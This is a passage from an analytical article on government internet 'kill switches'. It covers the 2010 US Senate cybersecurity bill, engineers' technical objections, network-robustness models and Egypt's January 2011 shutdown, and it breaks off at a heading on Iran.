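The committee approved the bill on 24 June by a voice vote, which SC Magazine's *Senate committee passes major cybersecurity legislation* (2010) and EPIC both described as unanimous. The committee's report lists nine members as present, including the conservative Republicans John McCain and Tom Coburn. This is evidence that the bill had support in both parties, though a voice vote does not record how each senator voted.

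Carper hoped to see the reforms on the President's desk by the end of the year, according to the committee's *Public, Private Sector Cyber Experts Assess Cybersecurity Bill* (2010). But the committee did not file its report until 15 December, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. ProPublica's *S.3480* lists the filing as the last major action on the bill. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

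The sponsors had also lacked White House support. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, described a three-way split among civil libertarians, the Democrats working on the issue in Congress, and the administration. According to the institute, the administration had not endorsed the bill and preferred to build on Section 706, the law that the sponsors called a sledgehammer.

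On 1 February 2011, with most of Egypt offline, the three senators said in a statement that they did not want a kill switch. Later that month they introduced a new version of the bill, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act (S. 413). It kept the provision for a national cyber emergency but stated that neither the President nor any other federal official "shall have the authority to shut down the Internet".

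That sentence ruled out at least the most extreme kind of kill switch, which critics had complained the old bill did not do. It did not define how much of the network a President could disable before that counted as shutting down the internet. A President might still have been allowed to issue an order to one large carrier or block all traffic from one country. By May the committee was holding a hearing on the administration's own plan, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Cyberspace*. Congress never passed S. 413.

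### Technical doubt or distrust

Technical arguments seem to have had very little effect on the bill. The June 2010 changes to the emergency power dealt with when the President could use it, for how long, on which systems and with what exceptions. None responded to a claim that a shutdown order would fail. CDT and Free Press worried about a shutdown because they assumed the President could carry one out. The most prominent doubt about feasibility came from Lieberman, who was defending the bill. The 2011 disclaimer also makes sense only as an answer to distrust, since legislators don't need to withhold a power they believe nobody could exercise.

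Distrust therefore explains most of what happened to the text, but it is much less certain that distrust also killed the bill. The Senate never held a vote, so no senator had to give a reason for opposing it. The report came very late in the session, the White House was unenthusiastic, and a competing bill from Rockefeller and Snowe reached the full Senate in the same week and also died.

The kill-switch controversy probably made S. 3480 harder to pass, but the bill might well have failed without it. In 2012 Lieberman and Collins tried again with a cybersecurity bill that left out the emergency power. Business groups opposed the bill's security standards, and that August its supporters failed to get the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

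## The technical arguments against a switch

While lawyers argued about what the 2010 bill would allow, engineers and security experts argued that a kill switch would fail or do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave one of the fullest early versions of this argument in *Internet Kill Switch*, posted on his blog on 12 July 2010. He was not sure what the bill permitted, so he discussed the idea in general. He thought only an attack on the scale of a war could justify a shutdown. The case for one, he wrote, rested on three false assumptions: that the United States could isolate itself from the rest of the world, that anyone could predict the effects, and that engineers could build the switch securely.

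In February 2011, just after Egypt came back online, the argument reached network operators, who would have to carry out a shutdown order. In *Weekend Gedankenexperiment*, a thread on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, Jay Ashworth (2011) asked readers to imagine an armed FBI agent telling their manager to "shut down the Internet", and asked how they would get email working again from home. Many readers instead discussed whether the order made sense.

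These critics and a few journalists raised seven objections. Most are good arguments against one kind of shutdown but poor ones against another.

### No central control

Schneier wrote, "There is no central authority. No nation is in charge." That is true of the global internet, but a President would give orders only to companies in the United States. Jon Swartz's USA Today article *Should the Internet have an 'off' switch?* (2011) put the number of American internet providers at 2,000 to 4,000. SecurityWeek's *Internet Kill Switch* argued that the government could not manage a shutdown on that scale. Officials would need a complete picture of the country's networks and routes, and a way to confirm the emergency and coordinate the response with all the companies.

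The more selective a shutdown is, the more officials need to know. They would need little more than a list of companies to cut off everybody. But to keep hospitals online while cutting off everyone around them, they would have to know which routes each hospital relies on, and closing one path might open another.

The number of providers also makes a shutdown look harder than it is, because a few large companies serve most customers. JC Dill, another contributor to Ashworth's thread, was glad that the United States lacked the four choke points that the Egyptian government had used. But Dill warned that many American households could choose only between their telephone company and their cable company, and that mergers were moving the country towards Egypt's position. Fred Baker (2011), an engineer at the router manufacturer Cisco, expected the larger number of American exchange points to make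 a shutdown "quite an operation", but he agreed that withdrawing routes could take out any connectivity.

One of Schneier's readers suggested that a simpler switch would be a list of contacts at the companies that run the main long-distance networks. The President would call them, and their own engineers would carry out the shutdown. Mark Kagan, who worked for a government IT contractor, told Swartz that the internet has no off button, only "a clear chain of command". He meant this as a reason to dismiss the idea, but a chain of command is enough for a government to shut down the internet if the people in it obey.

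### Rerouting and the mathematics of redundancy

Several of Schneier's readers objected that the internet was designed to work around missing parts. Dave Crocker (2011) told the operators' list a story he had never confirmed. In it, Van Jacobson, who wrote a program for tracing the path packets take, was at Stanford when an earthquake struck California in 1989. The phones weren't working, so he emailed his girlfriend across the bay in Berkeley and had a reply within minutes. His program showed that the traffic was going south to Los Angeles, across to the East Coast and back through the northern states.

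In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), the physicists Cohen, Erez and colleagues calculated how much damage of this kind a network can take before it no longer has one connected cluster containing a sizeable share of all its nodes. They modelled the network as nodes joined at random by links, and removed some of the nodes at random.

1. Follow a link to the node at its end. The path can continue only if that node has another link. The network therefore holds together only if the nodes reached in this way have more than two links on average.
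2. A node with many links is easier to reach, because more links lead to it. The relevant average is therefore higher than the plain mean. It is the mean of the squared number of links per node, divided by the mean number of links. Call this K. The network holds together if K is above 2.
3. Removing a random fraction p of the nodes also removes, on average, the same fraction of each surviving node's links. K falls to K(1 − p) + p.
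4. The network breaks up when this new value reaches 2, which happens at p = 1 − 1/(K − 1).

If chance alone decides which nodes are linked and the mean is 4 links per node, the variance is also 4, so the mean of the squares is 4² + 4 = 20. K is then 20/4 = 5, and the threshold is 1 − 1/(5 − 1), or 75%. Failures would have to remove three quarters of the nodes before the network broke into small, disconnected pieces.

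The internet does better in this model because its links are so unevenly distributed. Most nodes have very few links, but some have an enormous number, and squaring the number of links gives those nodes great weight. Cohen and his co-authors assumed that the share of nodes with k links falls off roughly as k to the power −2.5, which makes K about the cube root of the number of nodes. For a million nodes, K is about 100 and the threshold is 1 − 1/99, or about 99%.

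This result is much less reassuring about kill switches than it sounds. The surviving cluster gets thinner as nodes disappear. If 90% of the nodes are gone, many of the rest may still be able to reach each other, but losing that much of the network would be enough for any government that wanted a blackout.

Someone who wanted to stop the internet wouldn't choose nodes at random, either. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, repeats the calculation for an attacker who removes the best-connected nodes first. With the same exponent of 2.5 and at least one link per node, its equations show the network breaking up once about 5.6% of nodes are removed. By then the attacker has removed every node with more than about seven links, and roughly 38% of the surviving nodes' links had led to the removed nodes. Even before the network breaks up, it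 becomes very inefficient because the remaining paths get much longer.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) objected in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that engineers do not join routers at random. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so companies gather traffic from many customers near the edge of the network and carry it across the country on a few fast lines. The routers with the most links therefore sit at the edge, and losing one cuts off only the customers near it. The plans of Abilene, an American academic network with main routers in 11 cities, showed this pattern, with no hubs at the centre.

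The same researchers drew two small networks with the same distribution of links per node. One had its hubs in the middle, as networks generated by the physicists' model tend to, and the other imitated Abilene. The second could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic, and it outperformed the undamaged first network even after losing many of its most important routers.

This is a convincing reason not to apply the 5.6% figure to routers, but it doesn't settle how vulnerable the internet is to losing its hubs. In *The Internet may not be as vulnerable to centralized attacks*, a later discussion among operators, one participant accepted that the random model was wrong but was still waiting for an answer to tests on measured maps of the internet, where removing the hubs had done serious damage. The participant acknowledged that those maps might be flawed too.

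More importantly for a kill switch, a government would send its orders to companies, and one order to a large company can switch off all its routers at once. The relevant map is therefore that of autonomous systems. *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models* reports that this map has a densely interconnected core and is "extremely fragile" when an attacker removes the best-connected systems. Limits on what a single router can handle do not protect against such removals.

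### Failures and orders

The best reply to the rerouting argument came from an operator who signed as Bill (bmanning, 2011). Bill pointed out that routing around failures has little to do with whether a company obeys a legal order to stop forwarding packets. For Bill, the real question was whether people would refuse an unjust order at the risk of punishment or death.

In the four-network example from earlier, Home could still reach Shop after a digger cut the cable to North, because South carried the traffic. If the government orders both North and South to stop, Home's router will search for another path and find none. Rerouting depends on neighbouring networks continuing to carry traffic, and a national order to stop applies to all of them.

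The operators disagreed about which orders they would have to obey. One would have demanded legal papers before acting. Mark Newton, an Australian engineer, proposed turning off the room lights, saluting and announcing "Mission Accomplished", since a government agent wouldn't know the difference. Paul Ferguson thought a valid subpoena or national security letter would be enough, but Newton replied that those only compel companies to hand over records. George Bonser doubted that the federal government had authority over a cable between two machines in the same building. Another contributor thought existing law already let federal officials order carriers to disconnect. These objections concern legal authority and willingness to obey, and engineers who decided to comply would know how to do it.

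### The nuclear-war story

Hayden Katzenellenbogen asked in the same thread whether the internet wasn't created to survive nuclear strikes. Randy Bush (2011) replied "no. fable", and Baker called the idea an urban legend. The belief is common, even among scholars. *Towards attack tolerant networks* describes the internet as originally designed to withstand nuclear attacks, and *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* makes the same claim about the internet's basic protocols.

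The story goes back to a real plan for a different network, set out in Paul Baran's *On Distributed Communications* (1964), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force. Baran wanted several hundred communications stations to be able to stay in contact after an enemy attack. A star-shaped network fails when the enemy hits its centre, so he proposed a mesh with no central control point, in which each station would pass on standard blocks of data by the best path it could find.

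Baran tested the idea on a simulated grid of 324 stations, counting only those that survived and could still reach the largest surviving group. With about three times the minimum number of links, even heavy attacks isolated hardly any stations beyond the ones they destroyed. But past a certain level of damage, the network deteriorated quickly.

Nobody built Baran's network. He decided against going ahead in 1966, according to the summary of the Charles Babbage Institute's *Paul Baran Interview* (1990). The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, set up to connect computer researchers. *This internet, on the ground* (2021) describes how Larry Roberts of ARPA drew on Baran's work in developing ARPANET in 1967.

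ARPA's motives were mixed. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) quotes J. C. R. Licklider, who started the agency's computing programme. Licklider was excited about people and computers "really thinking together", and also believed that the military needed interactive computing for command and control. Barry Shein, an internet provider who joined the operators' discussion, recalled that another early reason for networking was to share supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, among the researchers across the country who needed them.

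Shein also thought that the common dismissal of the nuclear-war story as an urban legend was itself a myth, because engineers had noticed early on that packet networks withstand damage well. Crocker remembered people in the 1970s talking about surviving "hostile battlefield conditions", which might mean losing a few square miles of network, whereas a nuclear attack could mean losing thousands. The evidence suggests that ARPANET's builders were not preparing for nuclear war but used an idea that Baran had developed for that purpose.

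Even if the popular version were true, it would be a weak argument against a kill switch. Baran assumed that an enemy would destroy stations while their owners tried to keep them running. His design offered no protection if the owners switched the stations off.

### Telling foreign packets from domestic ones

The first assumption Schneier called false was that the United States could put up an electronic border. He accepted that it could cut off almost all international connections, but said some would remain through satellite phones, small providers in Canada and Mexico, and long-distance modem calls. He also argued that blocking all packets from China would not work, because nobody can tell what a packet is for by looking at it, and a sender can forge its return address. Popular Science's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong* (2011) added that Chinese or Iranian packets could arrive through other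 countries.

Forging a packet's source address is easy because routers deliver packets according to their destination. A computer in Shanghai can label its packets with an address in Ohio, and they will still arrive. Any replies go to Ohio, so forgery works better for flooding a website with junk than for breaking into a computer, which usually requires seeing the replies. An intruder can instead work through a hijacked machine in a third country. Either way, the victim may not know whom to block. Schneier cited the attacks of July 2009, which probably came from North Korea but might have come from England or Florida.

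This objection is strong against an order to cut off one country, the example Lieberman had given on CNN, but weak against an order to cut off every foreign country. Operators who block everything that arrives on the international cables don't need to read return addresses, because every packet arriving on those cables has come from abroad. The remaining leaks would still matter, because a modem call, though far too slow to flood anybody, is fast enough to send a short command to computers already inside the country.

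### Attackers already inside

Popular Science argued that a border would do little to stop attackers, and that a kill switch would therefore be useless, because anyone can rent servers anywhere, including in the United States. Its example was Bredolab, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers under common control. By the magazine's count, Bredolab had 30 million infected machines sending spam when Dutch police shut it down in late 2010. Its operators ran it from just over 140 servers leased in the Netherlands, and the man arrested was Armenian.

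The example supports that conclusion less than it seems to. Bredolab's command servers were in the Netherlands, so closing the American border would have cut the infected American machines off from the people controlling them. The botnet's owners could have avoided this by renting some American servers beforehand, and anyone planning to attack a country with a known kill switch would presumably do so. The police stopped Bredolab without taking any country offline, which is a better remedy.

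A contributor to the operators' thread thought the most likely attack would come from malicious software that had spread unnoticed through millions of ordinary computers before being activated. Cutting the international links at that point would achieve little, the contributor argued, and might even be what the attacker wanted. The contributor would rather have the government help operators recognise the hostile traffic and disconnect the infected machines.

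Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's essay, suggested that attackers could use a kill switch as a trigger by writing software that does its damage when the connection disappears. A shutdown would still stop infected computers from attacking others over the internet, but it would not protect the infected computers themselves, and it would make it harder to send them a repair.

So a border closure wouldn't stop a prepared attacker. This objection doesn't apply to the narrower measure of disconnecting a power company's control computers, which would block hijacked machines in Ohio as well as Shanghai. But disconnecting the control computers would be too late if the attacker's software were already on them.

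### The switch as a target

Schneier disputed a third assumption, that engineers could build the switch securely. He argued that every internet system has had weaknesses, and that a weakness in this one would let an intruder shut down the internet, which terrorists had never managed to do. Because a justified shutdown would be so rare, any actual shutdown would more likely be caused by an accident or a hacker.

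He gave no figures, but suppose that a real need for a shutdown arises once in a hundred years, and that each year the switch has a 2% chance of going off by mistake or through sabotage. There would then be two wrongful shutdowns for every justified one. For the switch to do more good than harm, its designers must make wrongful shutdowns rarer than real emergencies, and they can't test that against experience because such an emergency has never happened.

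Popular Science noted that an attacker might get the government to use the switch by faking a cyberattack, without breaking into the switch. Martin Millnert told the operators' list that central control makes a network less robust and more attractive to attack, and Ferguson (2011) agreed completely.

This is probably the best technical objection to a purpose-built switch, where a single console or command operates equipment all over the country. It is weaker against the contact list that Schneier's reader proposed. To misuse the list, an intruder would have to deceive many companies, and engineers at any of them might ask questions. But calling many companies also makes the shutdown slower, and the purpose of a kill switch is speed. The mobile-phone procedure of 2006 involves the same trade-off.

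### Giving the orders and restarting

A shutdown could also disrupt the communications needed to manage it. Charles Wyble (2011) asked the operators whether the federal government had enough of its own network to keep working, and how much telephone service would survive if agents closed the main exchange points. Jack Bates replied that telephone companies were increasingly carrying calls over the same networks as internet traffic because it was cheaper. An official who ordered a shutdown by phone might therefore be unable to call back to cancel it. Another contributor wondered whether operators needed a separate emergency line between them.

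Few of those who answered Ashworth's original question could have restored much alone. Ryan Wilkins had enough radios, cables and routers to connect the neighbours within hours, and might have borrowed satellite equipment from work, but somebody at the other end would have had to be listening. Josh Smith thought it would be hard to reach much beyond the neighbourhood. Hank Nussbacher kept a printed list of contacts. Ken Chase remembered an old way of exchanging email by modem over the telephone network, then realised that the line at home had broadband but no telephone service. One participant asked whether anyone could restart without leading the government to attempt "a second shutdown with a bullet".

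The Facebook outage described earlier shows how an organisation can lose the tools it needs to recover. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to a routine maintenance command meant to measure the available capacity of its backbone, the private network between its data centres. An auditing program should have stopped the mistake, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

The routes to its DNS servers disappeared because of a safety feature. The servers withdraw their own routes when they can't reach the data centres, because that normally means their local connection is faulty. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their routes.

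Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the ordinary network or the backup network meant for emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools had also failed because they needed DNS. The company sent people to the buildings, where defences against intruders slowed its own staff. The equipment was also designed to be hard to alter, even for someone with physical access.

After restoring the backbone, the engineers had to increase the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and turning everything back on at once could have endangered the electrical systems and crashed the services again. The engineers drew on drills in which the company takes a whole data centre or region offline, but they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

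Facebook had one management and owned its equipment, yet it needed most of a working day to recover. A national restart would involve thousands of companies, many of which rely on each other's services to restart. But Facebook's outage was an accident, and a government planning a shutdown could cut off only the operators' customers and leave the operators' own control networks running. The outage is good evidence that improvising a shutdown would be dangerous and that recovery would be uneven, but it does little to show that a country could not restore service.

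### The cost of the cure

Schneier's main objection was that the switch was "too coarse a hammer." Attackers use the internet, but its other users far outnumber them. He thought that shutting down even part of it during a foreign military attack would do far more damage than it could prevent.

The second assumption he called false was that anyone could predict the damage from a shutdown. He asked whether cash machines and stock exchanges would work, which emergency services would fail, how trucks, trains and airlines would manage, and how much of the military's supply system would stop. His claim that the effects are unknowable is in some tension with his claim that they would certainly be worse than the attack. A defender of the switch could also reply that the effects of a major cyberattack are just as hard to predict. But a shutdown is certain to cut off hospitals, banks and families when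 they most need to communicate, while its benefit depends on the attack being one that a shutdown can stop.

The claims that a shutdown would leak and that it would be catastrophic can both be true, despite a similar tension between them. Hardly any shopkeepers have a satellite phone or an account with an obscure Canadian provider, but a determined attacker can arrange both in advance. The leaks would therefore do little for the public but would help the shutdown's targets a good deal.

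The damage would also spread abroad. Matthew Petach (2011) told the operators that removing the United States would be local damage and that everyone else would still have the internet. Matthew Moyle-Croft, who worked for an Australian provider, disagreed. He said that most of Australia's international connections went to the United States, and that quite a few of its providers would have had no others. He added that Asian carriers were so poorly linked to each other that losing America would cut some of them off from their neighbours. Chase, writing from Toronto, guessed that 80% of Canada would go down too.

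Supporters of the Senate bill answered that they wanted a targeted power. Tom Kellermann of Core Security Technologies told Swartz that it meant "taking a scalpel" to key services to protect them. If the choice is between disconnecting a dam's control computers for a day and letting an attacker open the gates, the cost argument favours disconnecting them. Schneier's objection is very strong against a national blackout but hardly applies to a case like the dam.

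The two sides were also closer on prevention than their argument suggested. Ira Winkler, a security expert who strongly supported the bill, told Swartz that the worst part was that anyone could reach critical infrastructure over the internet at all. Schneier wanted to spend the money a kill switch would cost on securing that infrastructure. If a utility has already taken its control computers off the internet, the President does not need to order it to disconnect them.

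## Egypt, January 2011

Six months after Schneier's essay, the Egyptian government took most of its country off the internet in about twenty minutes. Protests against President Hosni Mubarak had begun on 25 January 2011. That afternoon the authorities blocked Facebook and Twitter, according to *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013). Protesters kept using both through mirror sites, which relay a blocked service from another address, and the government lifted the block that evening. The shutdown came the night before the next big protest, which was due on Friday 28 January.

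### How the routes disappeared

Outsiders could watch Egypt drop out of the world's routing tables. The company Renesys collected these tables from hundreds of providers, and its chief technology officer, James Cowie, reported the shutdown within hours in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011). Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues later reconstructed the shutdown from public archives of BGP messages in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2013), counting the blocks of Egyptian addresses to which the rest of the world still had a route.

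| Cairo time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 January, 22:00 | 2,928 Egyptian address blocks have a route |
| 22:24 | 15 blocks of one provider disappear; over the next two hours the losses reach 236 |
| 28 January, 00:12 | The main drop begins, and about 2,500 blocks disappear within 20 minutes |
| 01:30 | 176 blocks remain |
| 31 January, 22:46 | The 83 blocks of the provider Noor disappear |
| 2 February, 11:29 | The first routes return |
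| 11:56 | More than 2,500 blocks are back |

Cowie gave a higher figure, about 3,500 routes, and described the withdrawals as almost simultaneous at 00:34. The two counts may differ because the same addresses can appear divided into different blocks at different monitoring points.

The largest providers went offline one after another. Scientific American's *How Was Egypt's Internet Access Shut Off?* lists Telecom Egypt, Raya, Link Egypt, Etisalat Misr and Internet Egypt, with an average of about three minutes between shutdowns. Cowie inferred that someone in the government had phoned each company in turn, since an automatic system would have cut them all off at once. An engineer would then have logged in to the routers and changed one or two lines of configuration, which takes effect in about thirty seconds.

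Dainotti and colleagues were more cautious. Routers sometimes delay BGP messages and send them in batches, and their clocks differ, so the order in which routes vanished does not reliably show the order in which decisions were made. The time gaps are consistent with a round of phone calls, but also with a single order that five companies each carried out at their own speed.

The mobile phone companies shut down their networks in most areas on the morning of 28 January. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia across Egypt kept working. Routing data can't identify the official who ordered the shutdown. According to Gerbaudo, an Egyptian court later held Mubarak and other members of his government responsible and fined them tens of millions of dollars. Gerbaudo wrote in 2013 that engineers were still debating the technical details.

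### Noor and the other exceptions

Noor kept all its routes at first. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange and two large banks, and many people assumed that the government had spared it for that reason. Cowie told Scientific American that Noor might equally have received the call and ignored it. The exchange also used other providers, and only one of its website's four usual addresses was Noor's.

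Noor's routes lasted nearly four days. Two hours after they disappeared, Thomas (2011) reported in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, a post to the operators' mailing list, that the number of surviving Egyptian blocks had fallen from about 204 to 98.

A few of the state provider's blocks stayed up through foreign carriers, and at least three of them answered test messages from Italy on 1 February. Nobody cut off the Egyptian addresses in IPv6, a newer address format that hardly anyone used at the time. Dainotti and colleagues think this was probably an oversight, though they don't rule out quiet disobedience by the operators.

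Most Egyptians could not use any of these remaining options, and the mirror sites of 25 January were now useless without an internet connection. Only preparations that needed no network still worked. Some activists had announced meeting points on Facebook well in advance. Ahmed Samih, who ran a human rights group in Cairo, told Gerbaudo that he had written a plan for losing both internet and phone service. Even so, many of the activists Gerbaudo interviewed struggled to find their friends.

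### What it cost

The OECD, an economic research body whose members are mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at $90 million or more in a statement that Werthein (2011) reposted as *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services*. The estimate covers five days of lost telecommunications and internet revenue, at $18 million a day. Much of that was probably telephone revenue, since Egypt had 55 million mobile subscriptions and only 1.1 million fixed broadband lines.

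The estimate leaves out every other business that needed a connection. Egypt's outsourcing firms, which run call centres and help desks for customers abroad, were earning about $3 million per working day. The OECD also warned that the shutdown would make it "much more difficult in the future to attract foreign companies", according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011).

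The government also cut off its own portal, egypt.gov.eg, which lost its route at 00:28, according to CircleID (2011). But the $90 million cost was little more than a dollar per Egyptian, which would hardly deter a president who thinks he is about to lose power.

### Whether the shutdown spread the protests

The protests grew. Gerbaudo gives estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 people in Tahrir Square, in central Cairo, on 25 January and more than 200,000 in the city centre on the 28th. By six that evening the crowds had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army.

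The Cairo protests had centred on Tahrir Square until 28 January, when they broke out all over the city. Navid Hassanpour, a political scientist, argued in a 2011 conference paper that the shutdown had helped to cause this. Slee (2011) reports that the paper counted protests at eight separate places that day. According to CBS News, Hassanpour chose Egypt because the cut was so sudden and complete, which should make its effect easier to isolate. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) compares the events of 25 and 28 January minute by minute, using dozens of emails that organisers had sent before the first protest.

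The claim rests on a threshold model, in which people join a protest once a large enough share of their contacts has joined. Suppose a student will go out if 40% of her contacts do. Two of her ten contacts are protesting, so she stays at home. When the phones and the internet are cut off, she can reach only the four contacts she sees in person, including the two protesters. The share is now 50%, so she goes. If the protesters had been among the six people she lost touch with, the share would have fallen to zero. In this model, a shutdown can therefore spread a protest or suppress it, depending on who loses contact with whom.

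Hassanpour suggested that the shutdown also angered people who had stayed out of politics and drove others into the street to find out what was going on. Gerbaudo heard much the same from 15 middle-class activists in the summer of 2011. But accounts from people who joined the protests are weak evidence of why others stayed at home.

Two days in one country are thin evidence that the shutdown made the protests larger and more scattered. The turnout on 25 January had far exceeded expectations and persuaded many more people to come on the 28th, so the second protest would have been larger even without the shutdown. The meeting points activists had announced beforehand could account for some of the scattering. The government also cut the phones and the internet within hours of each other, and only 23 million of Egypt's 80 million people used the internet, so the loss of phone service may have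 mattered more. Slee found the paper valuable but unconvincing. *The Arab Spring* (2012), which models the revolution mathematically, concludes instead that the shutdown had little effect because the protests were already so large that nobody needed the internet to know about them.

The shutdown clearly failed to stop the protests, but it is much less clear whether it made them bigger. It may even have made them smaller. For example, if 400,000 people would have come with the phones working, a crowd of 200,000 was a partial success for the government.

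Later studies have the same difficulty. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Jan Rydzak and colleagues looked at shutdowns in several African countries and found no evidence that the shutdowns quelled protests, but could not show that they made protests worse either. *Disconnecting Dissent* cites research linking shutdowns to more deaths in Syria's civil war and to more protests and riots in India. Governments tend to order shutdowns when they expect trouble or plan to cause it, so these correlations don't show what effect the shutdowns had. Governments still order shutdowns despite the doubtful results. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, counts 304 in 2024.

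### Why the companies obeyed

Mubarak's government needed very few people to cooperate to cut Egypt off from the internet. Egypt's internet addresses belonged to 51 autonomous systems, but only a handful of large companies connected the country to networks abroad. Most of the undersea cable circuits led to the Ramses exchange in Cairo, which housed the state-controlled carrier's main equipment.

International Business Times reported some surprise that the cut was possible, since Egypt's telecommunications market was fairly diverse. Craig Labovitz, chief scientist of the network company Arbor Networks, told Network Computing that Egypt had opened the market to competition over the previous decade, but that the regulator had kept strong control over all licence holders (*Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout*). The government could therefore threaten every company in the same way.

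Libya's internet was even easier to shut down than Egypt's because one state-owned network dominated the country. When the government imposed an overnight "curfew" on 18 February, 12 of the 13 address blocks registered to Libya vanished within a few minutes.

### Counting the companies at the border

In late 2012 Renesys turned this explanation into a measure by counting the companies in each country that connected directly to a foreign provider. That count is roughly the number of phone calls a government would have to make to shut down the internet. Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?* reprinted Cowie's account. A year later, in *Internet Infrastructure*, Cowie (2013) checked the ranking against actual outages, counting every country that had lost at least 90% of its networks at some point since January 2012. The table combines the ranking with the outage counts,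 and the number of countries in its last row comes from 2012.

| Companies at the border | Risk of disconnection | Countries | Examples | Countries with a national outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Severe | 61 | Syria, Libya, Cuba | 12 |
| 3–9 | Significant | 72 | Egypt, Iran | 3 |
| 10–39 | Low | 60 | Mexico, China, Afghanistan | 2 |
| 40 or more | Resistant | 32 | United States, Britain, Russia | 0 |

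Companies matter more than cables in this ranking. Cuba connected two undersea cables in 2013, but one company still controlled every internet connection across the border. Syria had four cables when it went offline in November 2012. The head of the network company Cloudflare told eWeek, in *Syria Outage Sheds Light on U.S. 'Kill Switch' Concerns*, that somebody was unlikely to have cut all four at once. Afghanistan scored well because it relied on a mix of satellite services and lines through three neighbouring countries, which the government in Kabul could not turn off.

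The difference between the first row and the others is large enough to take seriously. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because even at the 1-in-30 risk of the group above, those 32 countries together would have had about a one-in-three chance of no outages. Cowie also counted outages of every kind. Several of the affected countries were small islands, and the outages in Bangladesh and Lebanon came from damage to or maintenance on a single cable that many companies shared. Many governments in the last group had probably never tried to cut their countries off.

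A toy model shows why the number of companies might matter. Suppose a government orders n companies to disconnect, and each independently obeys with probability 0.95. The probability that all of them obey is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.81 for 4 companies and 0.13 for 40.

The model gives the chance of a complete blackout, a very demanding standard. With 40 companies of equal size, 38 would obey on average, and 95% of customers would lose their connection. Having many companies makes it likely that some route out survives, but it does much less for the ordinary user. Although Noor stayed online, whether by defiance or exemption, CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services* (2011) reported that 93% of Egyptian networks were unreachable.

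The assumption that each company decides independently is also doubtful. All of them are subject to the same law, and their lawyers will read the same order. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the order is plainly lawful, in which case every company obeys, and a 5% chance that it is plainly unlawful, in which case none does. Each company still obeys with probability 0.95, but the probability that all of them obey is now also 0.95, whether there are 4 or 40. Real companies fall somewhere between acting independently and acting as one, since some will go to court and others will wait to see what their competitors do. A government that wants a reliable switch can therefore make the legal duty clearer and the penalty heavier without changing the number of companies.

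Cowie based his view of the United States on the law as much as on numbers. He expected American providers to pass a shutdown request to their lawyers, and injunctions and lawsuits to follow, because "there is no standing legal authority". If Congress created a clear authority, he added, "anything is possible". Section 706 arguably already gives the President that authority in a war.

### What Egypt did to the American argument

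The day after the shutdown, LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet (Renesys blog)* (2011) predicted that American politicians would say it validated the kill switch idea. In public, the sponsors of the Senate bill instead disowned the idea within days and wrote a disclaimer into their 2011 bill. Critics of the bill had been warning about a kind of shutdown that no large country had carried out, and they could now point to a president who had done so against his own citizens.

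Egypt's shutdown refuted the claim that the lack of a central authority protects a country's internet. The government had no master console and apparently didn't need one to cut the country off. The shutdown also showed that rerouting helps little against a government order to disconnect.

Egypt's quick recovery also made the fear that a country could not restart its internet look weaker. Most routes came back within half an hour, and Arbor Networks measured nearly normal traffic an hour after the first ones returned. But the Egyptian operators had kept their equipment running and, as far as anyone outside could tell, under their control. Facebook's engineers could not do that in 2021. Egypt's recovery is therefore little evidence of how a country would recover from a shutdown that also disabled the operators' own tools.

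The evidence is mixed on whether cutting a country's internet connections would stop attackers. The University of California, San Diego monitors a huge block of mostly unused internet addresses. Most of the traffic that arrives there is junk, much of it from infected computers looking at random for others to infect. Junk from Egypt fell sharply during the shutdown but never stopped, partly because withdrawing a route blocks incoming packets while some computers can still send packets out. Computers in a botnet need traffic in both directions because they wait for instructions. When a botnet began scanning the internet from thousands of computers around the world on 31 January, those in Egypt apparently didn't receive the command, and they joined in only after the routes returned. A shutdown can therefore stop malicious software that depends on commands from abroad, but not software that runs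 by itself.

Schneier was partly right about leaks, since a few routes stayed open. Libya's shutdown suggests that a determined government can target satellite connections too. A foreign satellite provider's routes stayed up, but traffic from its Libyan customers collapsed along with everyone else's. Dainotti and colleagues suspect that the government jammed the signal.

The shutdown strengthened the objection about cost. It hit banks, businesses and the government's own website, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February anyway. Egypt had no purpose-built switch, so the shutdown could not test whether a hacker might seize one. It also did not show whether officials could block one hostile country while leaving the rest of the world connected, which is what Lieberman had described on CNN.

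## Iran and Russia: networks rebuilt so that they can be cut off

Egypt's government shut down its network as it stood and lost its own website along with everyone else's. The governments of Iran and Russia have spent years rebuilding their networks so that a shutdown is easier to order and does less damage to the state. Iran started with far fewer companies linking it to foreign networks. Cowie's 2012 ranking put the number between three and nine, compared with at least forty for Russia.

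### Iran's gateway and its domestic network

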